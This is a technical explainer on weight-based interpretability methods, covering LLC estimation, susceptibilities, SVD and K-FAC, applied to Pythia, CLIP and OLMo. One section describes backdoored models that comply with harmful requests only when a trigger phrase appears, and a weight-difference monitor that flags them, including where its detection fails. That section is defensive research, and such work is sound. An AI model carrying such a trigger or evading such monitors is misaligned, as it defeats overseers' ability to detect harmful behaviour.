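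In the two-weight network that computes $w_1 w_2$ with a target of 1, the good settings form a thin strip along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Only the width of the strip shrinks with the tolerance, so the LLC is 1/2 even though there are two weights. It is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, although the largest curvature is about 50 times greater at the second point. If the target is 0, the loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1 w_2)^2$, and all four entries of the Hessian are zero when both weights are 0. Most changes to the weights from that point still raise the loss, and the LLC there is again 1/2.

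Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC, which is the same exponent when the volume includes only changes $\theta^* + Eu$ to the chosen part. The loss can be measured on the training data or on other text. In the two-weight network, each weight alone has a refined LLC of 1/2. These add up to 1, twice the network's LLC, because both values count the same constraint on the product of the weights.

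### Sampling only the chosen part

Nobody can measure a volume in two million dimensions directly, but an average over random draws gives the same exponent. Suppose that a researcher draws settings of the part with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K(u)}$, where the number $\tau$, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. If the volume follows the power law, the amount of space with an excess loss near $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda - 1}$. The average excess loss is then

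$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon^{\lambda-1} e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1} e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{\tau},$$

so multiplying it by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$. In practice the draws also need a term that keeps them near the trained weights, and the estimator is

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\big(\mathbb{E}_u\, L(\theta^* + Eu) - L(\theta^*)\big), \qquad p(u) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tau L(\theta^* + Eu) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|u\|^2\big).$$

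The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how far a weight can wander when the loss does not hold it back. The typical distance is $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

To produce the draws, researchers usually run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting from $u_0 = 0$, each step is

$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\tau E^\top \nabla L_B(\theta^* + E u_s) + \gamma u_s\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_s ,$$

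where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch of text and $\xi_s$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the part towards low loss, the middle term pulls it back to the trained weights, and the noise makes it explore. For a refined LLC, the researcher projects both the gradient and the noise onto the chosen part, so no other weight ever moves. The projection works equally well for a weight subspace, including one built from a detected feature.

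Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, an inverse temperature of 30 and a localisation strength of 200, which lets an unconstrained weight move by about 0.07. They ran four independent chains of 200 steps each and kept every draw. One estimate for one head therefore took 800 gradient steps.

For a quadratic loss there is an exact formula for the estimate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write $r^2$ for $1/\gamma$ and $\mu_i$ for the curvatures of the part, and obtain

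$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\tau r^2 \mu_i}{1 + \tau r^2 \mu_i}.$$

For three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and $\tau r^2 = 10$, the fractions are 0.999, 0.909 and 0.091, so the estimate, half their sum, is about 1.0. The true LLC is 1.5, since all three curvatures are positive. Raising $\tau r^2$ to 1,000 brings the estimate to 1.45. Lowering it to 0.0001 gives 0.005, and 99 percent of that comes from the steepest direction. The estimate therefore counts constrained directions when $\tau r^2$ is large and is a multiple of the trace of the Hessian when $\tau r^2$ is small.

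Rescaling the weights can also change the estimate, even though it leaves the LLC unchanged. At $(10, 0.1)$ in the two-weight network, the two weights have curvatures of 0.01 and 100. Each has a refined LLC of 1/2, but with $\tau r^2 = 10$ the estimates are 0.045 and 0.4995.

A negative estimate is the clearest sign that a sampling run has gone wrong, because a true LLC is never negative. It occurs when the starting point is not a minimum and the sampler finds points with lower loss nearby, which is likely partway through training. Wang and colleagues list this problem among the method's limitations and trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

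Another symptom is a loss that is still drifting when the run ends. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on the heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. In 90.5 percent of the runs they analysed, the average loss was higher in the second half of the retained draws than in the first. Discarding the early steps raised the estimates by a median factor of 1.89 but hardly changed the ranking of the components (the correlation was 0.994). For a separate set of measurements, they required four chains to agree closely and to contain the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws.

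### Attention heads over the course of training

Wang and colleagues first tried the refined LLC on a model with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and estimated the refined LLC of every head at many points during training.

The researchers first classified the heads by what they do, to have something to compare the curves with. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Prior Art" has appeared once in a document, they help to predict "Art" after the next "Prior". The other 11 are multigram heads, which store common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. The researchers assigned these roles by checking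 where each head attended and which predictions worsened most when they replaced its output with an average.

The refined LLC curves began close together and then separated, and heads with the same role tended to have curves of the same shape. Standard clustering algorithms recovered much of the classification without being given the roles, but when they divided the first layer into only two groups, they put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences ended with higher values, and heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower ones.

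The two induction heads finished training with nearly identical refined LLCs on the Pile, but one had a clearly higher value than the other on code from GitHub. Ablation was consistent with this difference, since removing that head did the most damage in passages full of punctuation and special characters. The curves for code also suggested that it had formed several thousand steps later than the other head, and tests of how well the model used repeated text gave the same order.

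The replacement data can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can only learn simple patterns. The refined LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads fell late in training, which suggested that these heads were switching from simple sequences to some other function. Further ablations showed that by then a second-layer head depended on them to close nested brackets.

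A simpler method ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC. It replaces a head's output with its output on another text and measures the rise in loss. The trace of the Hessian gave a similar final order but much noisier curves. The refined LLC showed more clearly how the heads changed during training, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads with confidence from their final values alone.

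### Responses to a small shift in the data

Comparing a head's refined LLC on two kinds of text takes two sets of sampling runs. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace the comparison with a derivative, which they call a susceptibility. They mix a small share $h$ of other text $q'$ into the training distribution $q$, giving $q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$. Let $\phi$ be the excess loss on the original data when only the chosen part moves. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as the new text enters:

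$$\chi = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\,\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Shifting the data changes the probability of each draw through the factor $e^{-\tau L_h}$. Differentiating this factor brings down $-\tau\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The probabilities must still add up to one, and correcting for that subtracts the product of the two averages. The result is a covariance over draws made with the original data:

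$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

The same draws therefore work for any number of shifts, including the smallest possible shift, which gives extra weight to one token in one context.

Suppose three draws of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On one token the loss rises by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so $\Delta L$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the susceptibility is $-0.0067$. On another token the loss falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $\Delta L$ is $-0.2$, $-0.4$ and $-0.6$ and the susceptibility is $+0.0133$. Damaging the head makes the first token harder to predict and the second one easier. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the head promotes the token and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses it.

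They applied the method to the same kind of 3-million-weight model. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of their datasets, computed a susceptibility for every token and every head, and ran a principal component analysis on the table of results. The first component explained 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

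The second component explained only 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, but it split the heads by function. The previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction heads, which together continue repeated sequences, all had positive loadings, and every other head had a negative one. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a chance match in both layers is unlikely. The same division also appeared in four models trained from different random starting points. A third component seemed related to matching brackets, though less clearly.

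Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and sorted pieces of text instead of heads. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context from 13 subsets of the Pile and computed each token's susceptibility for every attention head. Then they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They found 510 interpretable groups. Some were grammatical, such as the endings "'m" and "'ve", and others were as narrow as the exponent 2 in algebra or the comma in a list of email addresses. The same character could fall into different groups depending on its use. For example, full stops at the ends of sentences were grouped separately from decimal points.

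Half of these groups matched a feature from sparse autoencoders, which other researchers train on activations without sampling weights. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have little in common, but the autoencoders were trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. The other half may be patterns that autoencoders miss or products of the clustering. The groups stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which makes it less likely that the clustering produced them.

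### A test against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

In a tiny model, researchers can work out what each head does and check the refined LLC against it. Ji and colleagues tried to do the same with Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. They chose a task with a known solution, predicting the right closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of up to four kinds. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was correct at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. Most of the errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there.

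Before measuring any curvature, they identified 26 components that carry out the task. They removed components one at a time, restored them to a damaged model until it worked again, and traced the paths between them. They confirmed the components' roles with probes and interventions on subspaces. They then measured the curvature for all 144 components at each of the 154 published training checkpoints, using the KL divergence from each checkpoint's own predictions as the loss.

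At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Part of the agreement comes from the difference between heads and MLPs, since an MLP in this model has 16 times as many weights as a head. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs. Ji and colleagues made these estimates with a Metropolis sampler instead of SGLD. The sampler proposes a random move and accepts or rejects it according to the change in loss.

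The researchers used $\tau = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.1$, so $\tau r^2$ was 10. The curvatures of these components are so small that, with these settings, the estimate is nearly a multiple of the trace of the Fisher information. The two had a rank correlation of 0.997. The figure of 0.64 therefore reflects average curvature more than anything specific to the LLC.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the estimate and ablation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 such positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text. Scaling each component's output down by one percent, instead of removing it, gave almost the same correlation, so removing whole components did not cause the fall.

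The choice of units also made a large difference. In the main experiment, a displacement of 0.1 meant a tenth of the typical weight in each matrix. When the researchers instead moved every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlation rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. In theory, the LLC does not depend on this choice, but estimates at these settings do.

### Changes over training and the gain Fisher

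At first glance, the measurements over time suggest a closer relationship. For each component, Ji and colleagues compared the change in its Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with the change in the effect of ablating it. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97 percent of the components had a positive correlation.

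Much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. The Fisher traces of all the components fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late in training. Pairing each component's trace with the ablation effects of a typical component, instead of its own, gave a correlation of 0.50. A component's own history still mattered, because for 82 percent of the components, the trace matched the component's own ablation effects more closely than the median match with other components' effects.

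A further experiment shows why the traces move together. The researchers built hybrid models that took some groups of weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, and used them to divide each change in a component's trace among its causes. The component's own weights accounted for 21 percent of the change. Earlier layers, which supply its input, accounted for 35 percent, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44 percent. During the late rise, changes in the components' own weights lowered the trace, while changes in their inputs raised it. The curvature found by varying one component's weights therefore also depends on the weights around it.

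A more specific measurement comes from a single direction. Multiply a component's output by $1 + g$, and let $K(g)$ be the resulting KL divergence. Ji and colleagues call the second derivative the gain Fisher:

$$F_{gg} = \frac{d^2 K}{dg^2}\bigg|_{g=0}, \qquad K(g) \approx \tfrac12\, g^2 F_{gg}.$$

The Fisher trace sums the effects of changing each of a head's two million weights in turn. Many of those changes would produce outputs that the head never gives, so the sum largely reflects the strength of the incoming signal and the general sensitivity of later layers. The gain Fisher measures only the effect of making the head's actual output slightly stronger or weaker. Rewriting the value and output matrices as $MW_V$ and $W_O M^{-1}$ can change the trace but not the gain Fisher.

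The table gives the median correlations for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The middle row uses the quadratic formula with $\tau r^2$ increased to a million, so that the formula effectively gives the number of constrained directions.

| Measurement | With the component's own ablation effect | With a typical component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
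| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

When the researchers also adjusted for the gain Fisher, the correlation between the trace and ablation dropped from 0.51 to 0.07. The gain Fisher's near-perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because ablation sets $g$ to $-1$, so the two measurements are taken at the beginning and the end of the same curve. The gain Fisher is a gentle form of ablation that doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing output. Its score is weak evidence that the wider geometry of a head's weights reveals what the head does.

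The count of constrained directions has a different weakness. Its correlation with ablation was 0.47 across the 118 components outside the circuit, but 0.09 across the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues think the circuit components came to have more and more effect along directions that the data already constrained. For example, suppose a component's output is $s\theta$ with normal noise of variance 1, and the trained value of $\theta$ is 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any positive $s$, while setting $\theta$ to zero raises the expected loss by $s^2/2$. If $s$ grows from 1 to 3 during training, that increase in loss becomes nine times as large and the LLC does not change.

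### Keeping the draws where the predictions hold

All sampling estimates depend on the draws staying close enough to the trained model to describe it. Ji and colleagues found that SGLD violates this assumption badly in Pythia-1B. They defined a region in which a changed model still behaves like the original, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a change in loss of at most 0.1 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. They also required that no weight matrix move by more than half the size of its typical weight. They then ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each, and recorded where the chains ended.

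| Run | Localisation $\gamma$ | Median distance moved, in typical weights | Chains ending inside the region | Average loss of the whole-model run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no sampling | – | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Settings of their own large sweep | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard library settings, small steps | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Very strong localisation | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

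A model that gave all 50,304 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.83, so the sampler in the sweep had made the whole model little better than guessing. In a typical step, the noise was about 100,000 times larger than the gradient term. With the library settings, the gradient was strong enough to affect the sampling, but it fine-tuned the model on the sampled text, so the loss fell below its starting value and most of the LLC estimates were negative.

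Tighter localisation does not solve the problem. To hold a typical weight within five percent of its size, $\gamma$ has to be about 700,000. At that strength the gradient hardly affects the draws, so they reflect the localisation term and not the model.

To address this, Ji and colleagues replaced the random walk with changes drawn directly from a normal distribution of chosen width. They discarded any change that left the region and weighted the rest by $e^{-\tau K}$. With a width of 0.025 times a typical weight, every draw stayed inside the region for 99.96 percent of the component–checkpoint pairs tested. With a width of 0.2 times a typical weight, that was true of only 52 percent.

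The weighting is reliable only while $\tau$ is small enough for all the draws to count about equally. In that range, the quadratic part of the estimate matched a multiple of the Fisher trace to within 0.4 percent, and higher-order terms added only a little. For larger $\tau$, the researchers estimated the spread of curvatures from Hessian–vector products and put it into the quadratic formula. The resulting count kept growing, about fourfold for every tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ up to a million and faster after that, because no gap in curvature separates the directions that matter from those that don't. Any LLC reported for such a component therefore depends on the value of $\tau r^2$ used.

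Inside the region, corrections to the quadratic formula were only about 0.03 percent of the estimate at $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$. So the LLC's sensitivity to directions where the curvature vanishes, which sets it apart from the Hessian in theory, made almost no measurable difference. When the researchers sampled at much higher $\tau$, where a difference might appear, many of the chains failed their checks.

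These results come from one model and one artificial task, and they do not show that the earlier estimates in small models were wrong. Wang and colleagues used stronger localisation relative to their step size, on a model with 3 million weights, and independent tests supported their groupings. Even the Pythia-1B estimates from draws far from the trained weights carried some information, since they rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket. But they describe how a component responds to severe damage, not how tightly the data constrain it. The same doubt applies to susceptibilities, because they are covariances over SGLD draws, and Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their main limitation. Susceptibilities also need a separate sampling run for every component, so checking how far the draws have moved would add little computation.

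## Splitting a matrix by singular values or by curvature

The LLC and the Fisher trace each give one number for a whole head or MLP. To learn what the weights compute, a researcher has to split them into pieces small enough to interpret. The singular value decomposition (SVD) does this using only the weight matrix. K-FAC, a method developed to speed up training, also accounts for the matrix's inputs and how much its outputs affect the model's predictions.

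### Reading singular vectors

SVD writes a matrix of rank $r$ as a sum of $r$ simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The input directions $v_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, as are the output directions $u_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and, by convention, sorted from largest to smallest. For an input $x$, piece $k$ multiplies the dot product $v_k^\top x$ by $\sigma_k$ and adds that much of $u_k$ to the output. Keeping only the first $r$ pieces gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared errors in the entries.

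For an attention head, researchers usually decompose the product $W_O W_V$, because a change of internal coordinates can alter the singular values of either matrix alone but leaves the product unchanged. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional head, the product has 16.8 million entries but splits into at most 128 pieces. To include a bias vector $b$, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a constant 1 to the input and adds $b$ to the matrix as an extra column, so that $Wx + b$ becomes a single product. It can then decompose attention and MLP layers in the same way.

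The output directions of a head lie in the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply one by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. If the top tokens were "fire", "flame" and "burning", the piece would seem to write something about fire. The bottom of the list matters as much as the top, because flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves the piece unchanged. This method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the head's layer as it does at the end of the network, which is most likely to hold for late layers.

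Beren Millidge and Sid Black brought the method to interpretability researchers' attention in 2022. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites their observation that SVD of a transformer's weights often gives interpretable directions. When Millidge and Black deleted single directions, this affected tokens with related meanings. Changing the network's final output was harder, apparently because many layers did similar work. Davis Brown, who had tried SVD on image classifiers, commented that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In one classifier, it tended to represent something like fur or hair, which is common to many classes.

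Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. They treat each resulting piece as a detector for some input pattern and a vector that the detector adds to the output. They found the dominant pathways with orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train a second network, such as SAEs.

Singular values don't show a researcher which parts of a matrix can be ignored. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small have full rank, and that most of even their 100 smallest singular values are well above zero. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares matrices from BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-weight Llama model with what would be expected if their weights were random. Some types of matrix differ clearly from random ones in their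 smallest singular values as well as their largest. A part with a small singular value can therefore hold something that the model learned.

### Naming the directions in CLIP's attention heads

A list of tokens describes a direction only crudely. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses phrases instead. It studies CLIP, a model that maps images and short texts to vectors in one shared space. CLIP processes images with a transformer, and one projection maps the singular vectors of that transformer's attention heads into the shared space, where they can be compared with the vector for any phrase. The method, called SITH, takes its phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

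Choosing the single closest phrase can mislead, because a direction for "a red apple" might match only "red" or only "apple". SITH approximates each direction by a sum of several concepts with positive coefficients, which it adds one at a time. Let $r$ be the part of the direction still unexplained and $S$ the set of concepts chosen so far. The next concept is the one whose vector $c$ has the highest score

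$$r^\top c + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{c' \in S} c^\top c' .$$

The first term in the score favours concepts that explain what remains, and the second favours concepts similar to those already on the list. With five concepts per direction, the list for the top direction of one head was "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. The list for the top direction of another head included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so that direction seems to represent pairs. Gentile and colleagues also had a language model rate how coherent the lists were. The good ratings are weak evidence about the heads, because the second term is designed to produce coherent lists.

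Editing the model is a better test. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, and CLIP often classifies the bird by the background. Gentile and colleagues worked on the last four of CLIP's 24 layers, which together have 64 heads with 64 directions each. They used a language model to identify which concept lists described backgrounds, then set the singular values of the corresponding directions to zero.

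| What they removed | Accuracy on all images (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels were good enough to guide an edit, although removing whole heads gave most of the same benefit. Other edits had smaller effects. Suppressing directions related to nudity and violence raised the share of unsafe text queries that retrieved the matching safe image from 29.3 to 29.5 percent. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task improved accuracy on three classification datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

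Gentile and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of flowers, pets or birds. The singular vectors of its heads hardly changed. But when they subtracted the old weights from the new ones and decomposed the difference, most of the directions matched the new subject. After training on flowers, for example, the top directions included "alpine flowers".

### The difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one

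Language models can be compared with their own earlier versions in the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

and apply SVD to $\Delta W$ for the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix of every layer. They keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.

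The monitor runs the model on ordinary text and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any text whose similarity to any direction falls outside its recorded range. Suppose $n-1$ ordinary texts have set the ranges for $t$ directions. The next ordinary text has a chance of at most about $2/n$ of setting a new high or low along any given direction, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to one percent after 256,000 texts.

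Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93 percent of the responses to prompts with the phrase, and in the ninth it flagged 67 percent. The trigger words in that setup included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary text, and detection improved greatly with other words. False alarms stayed below one percent throughout.

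Detection rates varied more across models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. The method flagged 91 percent of responses about Harry Potter in one such model and 95 percent of harmful content in another. In a third, which had "unlearned" hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36 percent.

The subtraction seems to be essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. The full weights include everything the model learned in pretraining, while $\Delta W$ contains only the recent change, which may be dominated by a few directions. If fine-tuning added a single rank-one matrix to the weights, SVD of the difference would recover it exactly.

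They also used the directions to audit three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million transcripts through each model and had a language model describe the transcripts with the most extreme similarity to each direction. Emojis appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen did use emojis more often, in 50 percent of responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

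The audit can't reveal a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger. The number of directions about a topic is also a poor guide to how much of the training data was about that topic. About 2 to 4 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning examples concerned politics, but none of its directions did. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that those examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### When the true pieces are not at right angles

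SVD fails in a predictable way if the pieces that a model uses are not orthogonal. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that one feature arrives as the input $(1,0)$ and another as $(0,1)$, and that the layer writes $(3,1)$ for the first and $(1,3)$ for the second. Two mechanisms then make up the matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

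Their outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they can't both be output directions of an SVD. The decomposition gives instead

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 4 and 2. One piece reads and writes along $(1,1)$, the sum of the two features, and the other along $(1,-1)$, their difference. The first feature now produces $(2,2)$ from one piece and $(1,-1)$ from the other, so neither piece belongs to it alone. If a researcher deleted the weaker piece, the layer would write $(2,2)$ for both features, and later layers could no longer tell them apart.

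A researcher cannot tell from the matrix alone which description is right. If the inputs in practice were $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the SVD pieces would be the right ones.

Superposition makes the problem worse, because SVD never gives more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Take the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, call their unit vectors $d_1, d_2, d_3$, and add a matrix that reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction. That matrix is

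$$d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top + d_3d_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

SVD returns two pieces for the three features. Both have a singular value of 1.5, and any two perpendicular directions would serve equally well.

Singular values that are close but not equal cause a milder form of the same problem. A 2×2 matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.005 turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. Small amounts of noise in training could therefore mix two singular vectors whose singular values are close.

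This is consistent with the results on CLIP and backdoors, because an edit or a detector can work with a direction that only overlaps with the property of interest. Explaining how the layer works, however, requires finding its actual parts, and researchers have since tried to learn parts that need not be orthogonal.

### Curvature from inputs and gradients

SVD also doesn't account for which inputs the matrix receives. A large singular value has no effect if the inputs produced by real text have no component along its input direction. Curvature accounts for the inputs, and for a single matrix it has a convenient structure.

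Let $a$ be the input to $W$ at one token position and $s = Wa$ the output. The loss depends on $W$ only through $s$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, which the model computes by working backwards from its prediction. Since $s_i = \sum_j W_{ij} a_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\, a_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W\, \ell = g a^\top .$$

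The gradient for a whole matrix, with perhaps 16.8 million entries, is the product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each. The Fisher information averages products of pairs of gradient entries, so its entry for the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j g_k a_l]$. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l], \qquad F_W \approx A \otimes G, \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\; G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

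For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $A$ and $G$ together take up 134 megabytes, compared with 1.1 petabytes for the full curvature matrix. The usual calculation treats each token position as a separate example, although the gradient for a whole text is a sum over its positions.

The eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$ then give the steep and flat directions of the matrix. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then $u_i v_j^\top$ is a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Adding $\varepsilon u_i v_j^\top$ to the weights changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12 \varepsilon^2 \lambda_i \mu_j$ in KL divergence. The curvature is high when the input direction is strongly active and the output direction strongly affects the predictions. Any matrix is a weighted sum of these directions,

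$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j ,$$

which a researcher can sort from steepest to flattest.

Data can fix SVD's failure on the two-feature matrix. Suppose the input is $(1,0)$ on 90 percent of tokens and $(0,1)$ on the rest. Then $A$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, its eigenvectors are the two features, and splitting $W$ along them recovers the two mechanisms. But if both features were equally common, $A$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, so its eigenvectors would not single out the two features. K-FAC also cannot separate features whose input directions overlap, because the eigenvectors it uses are orthogonal.

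The K-FAC approximation goes wrong if the inputs $a$ and gradients $g$ are related. Suppose that $a$ and $g$ are both $(1,0)$ on 60 percent of tokens and both $(0,1)$ on the other 40 percent. The true curvature is 0.6 for the top-left weight, 0.4 for the bottom-right weight and zero for the other two. K-FAC gives 0.36 and 0.16 for the first two and 0.24 for each of the others. The EK-FAC correction keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each of them, which gives the true curvature in this example.

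### Removing the flattest directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for the weights that a language model uses to recite its training data. Earlier work had linked memorisation to steep curvature, because a small change to the weights can spoil a memorised passage. Merullo and colleagues argue that the relationship reverses when curvature is averaged over a large body of text. The loss on each memorised passage curves steeply along its own directions, which hardly any other text uses. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one text in a million and almost none on the rest, its average curvature is only about 0.001, far below that of a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text.

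Activations in OLMo-2 7B were consistent with this account. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of 32, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the steepest tenth 26 percent more strongly.

The researchers then edited the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25, changing only the two matrices in each MLP that read from the residual stream. They estimated $A$ and $G$ for each matrix from about 20 million tokens and ranked every pair $(i,j)$ by its curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Starting with the highest curvature, they kept pairs until they had 60 percent of the total, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest.

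To measure recitation, they gave the model the start of a memorised passage and checked whether it continued word for word. They used passages from its training data and a separate set of historical quotations. For comparison, they tested an edit based on SVD and Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

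| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet mostly suppressed the kind of text it had learned from, while the K-FAC edit also suppressed quotations. The K-FAC edit doesn't need examples of memorised text to rank the directions, though Merullo and colleagues used some to choose the layers. The edit raised perplexity by 20 percent.

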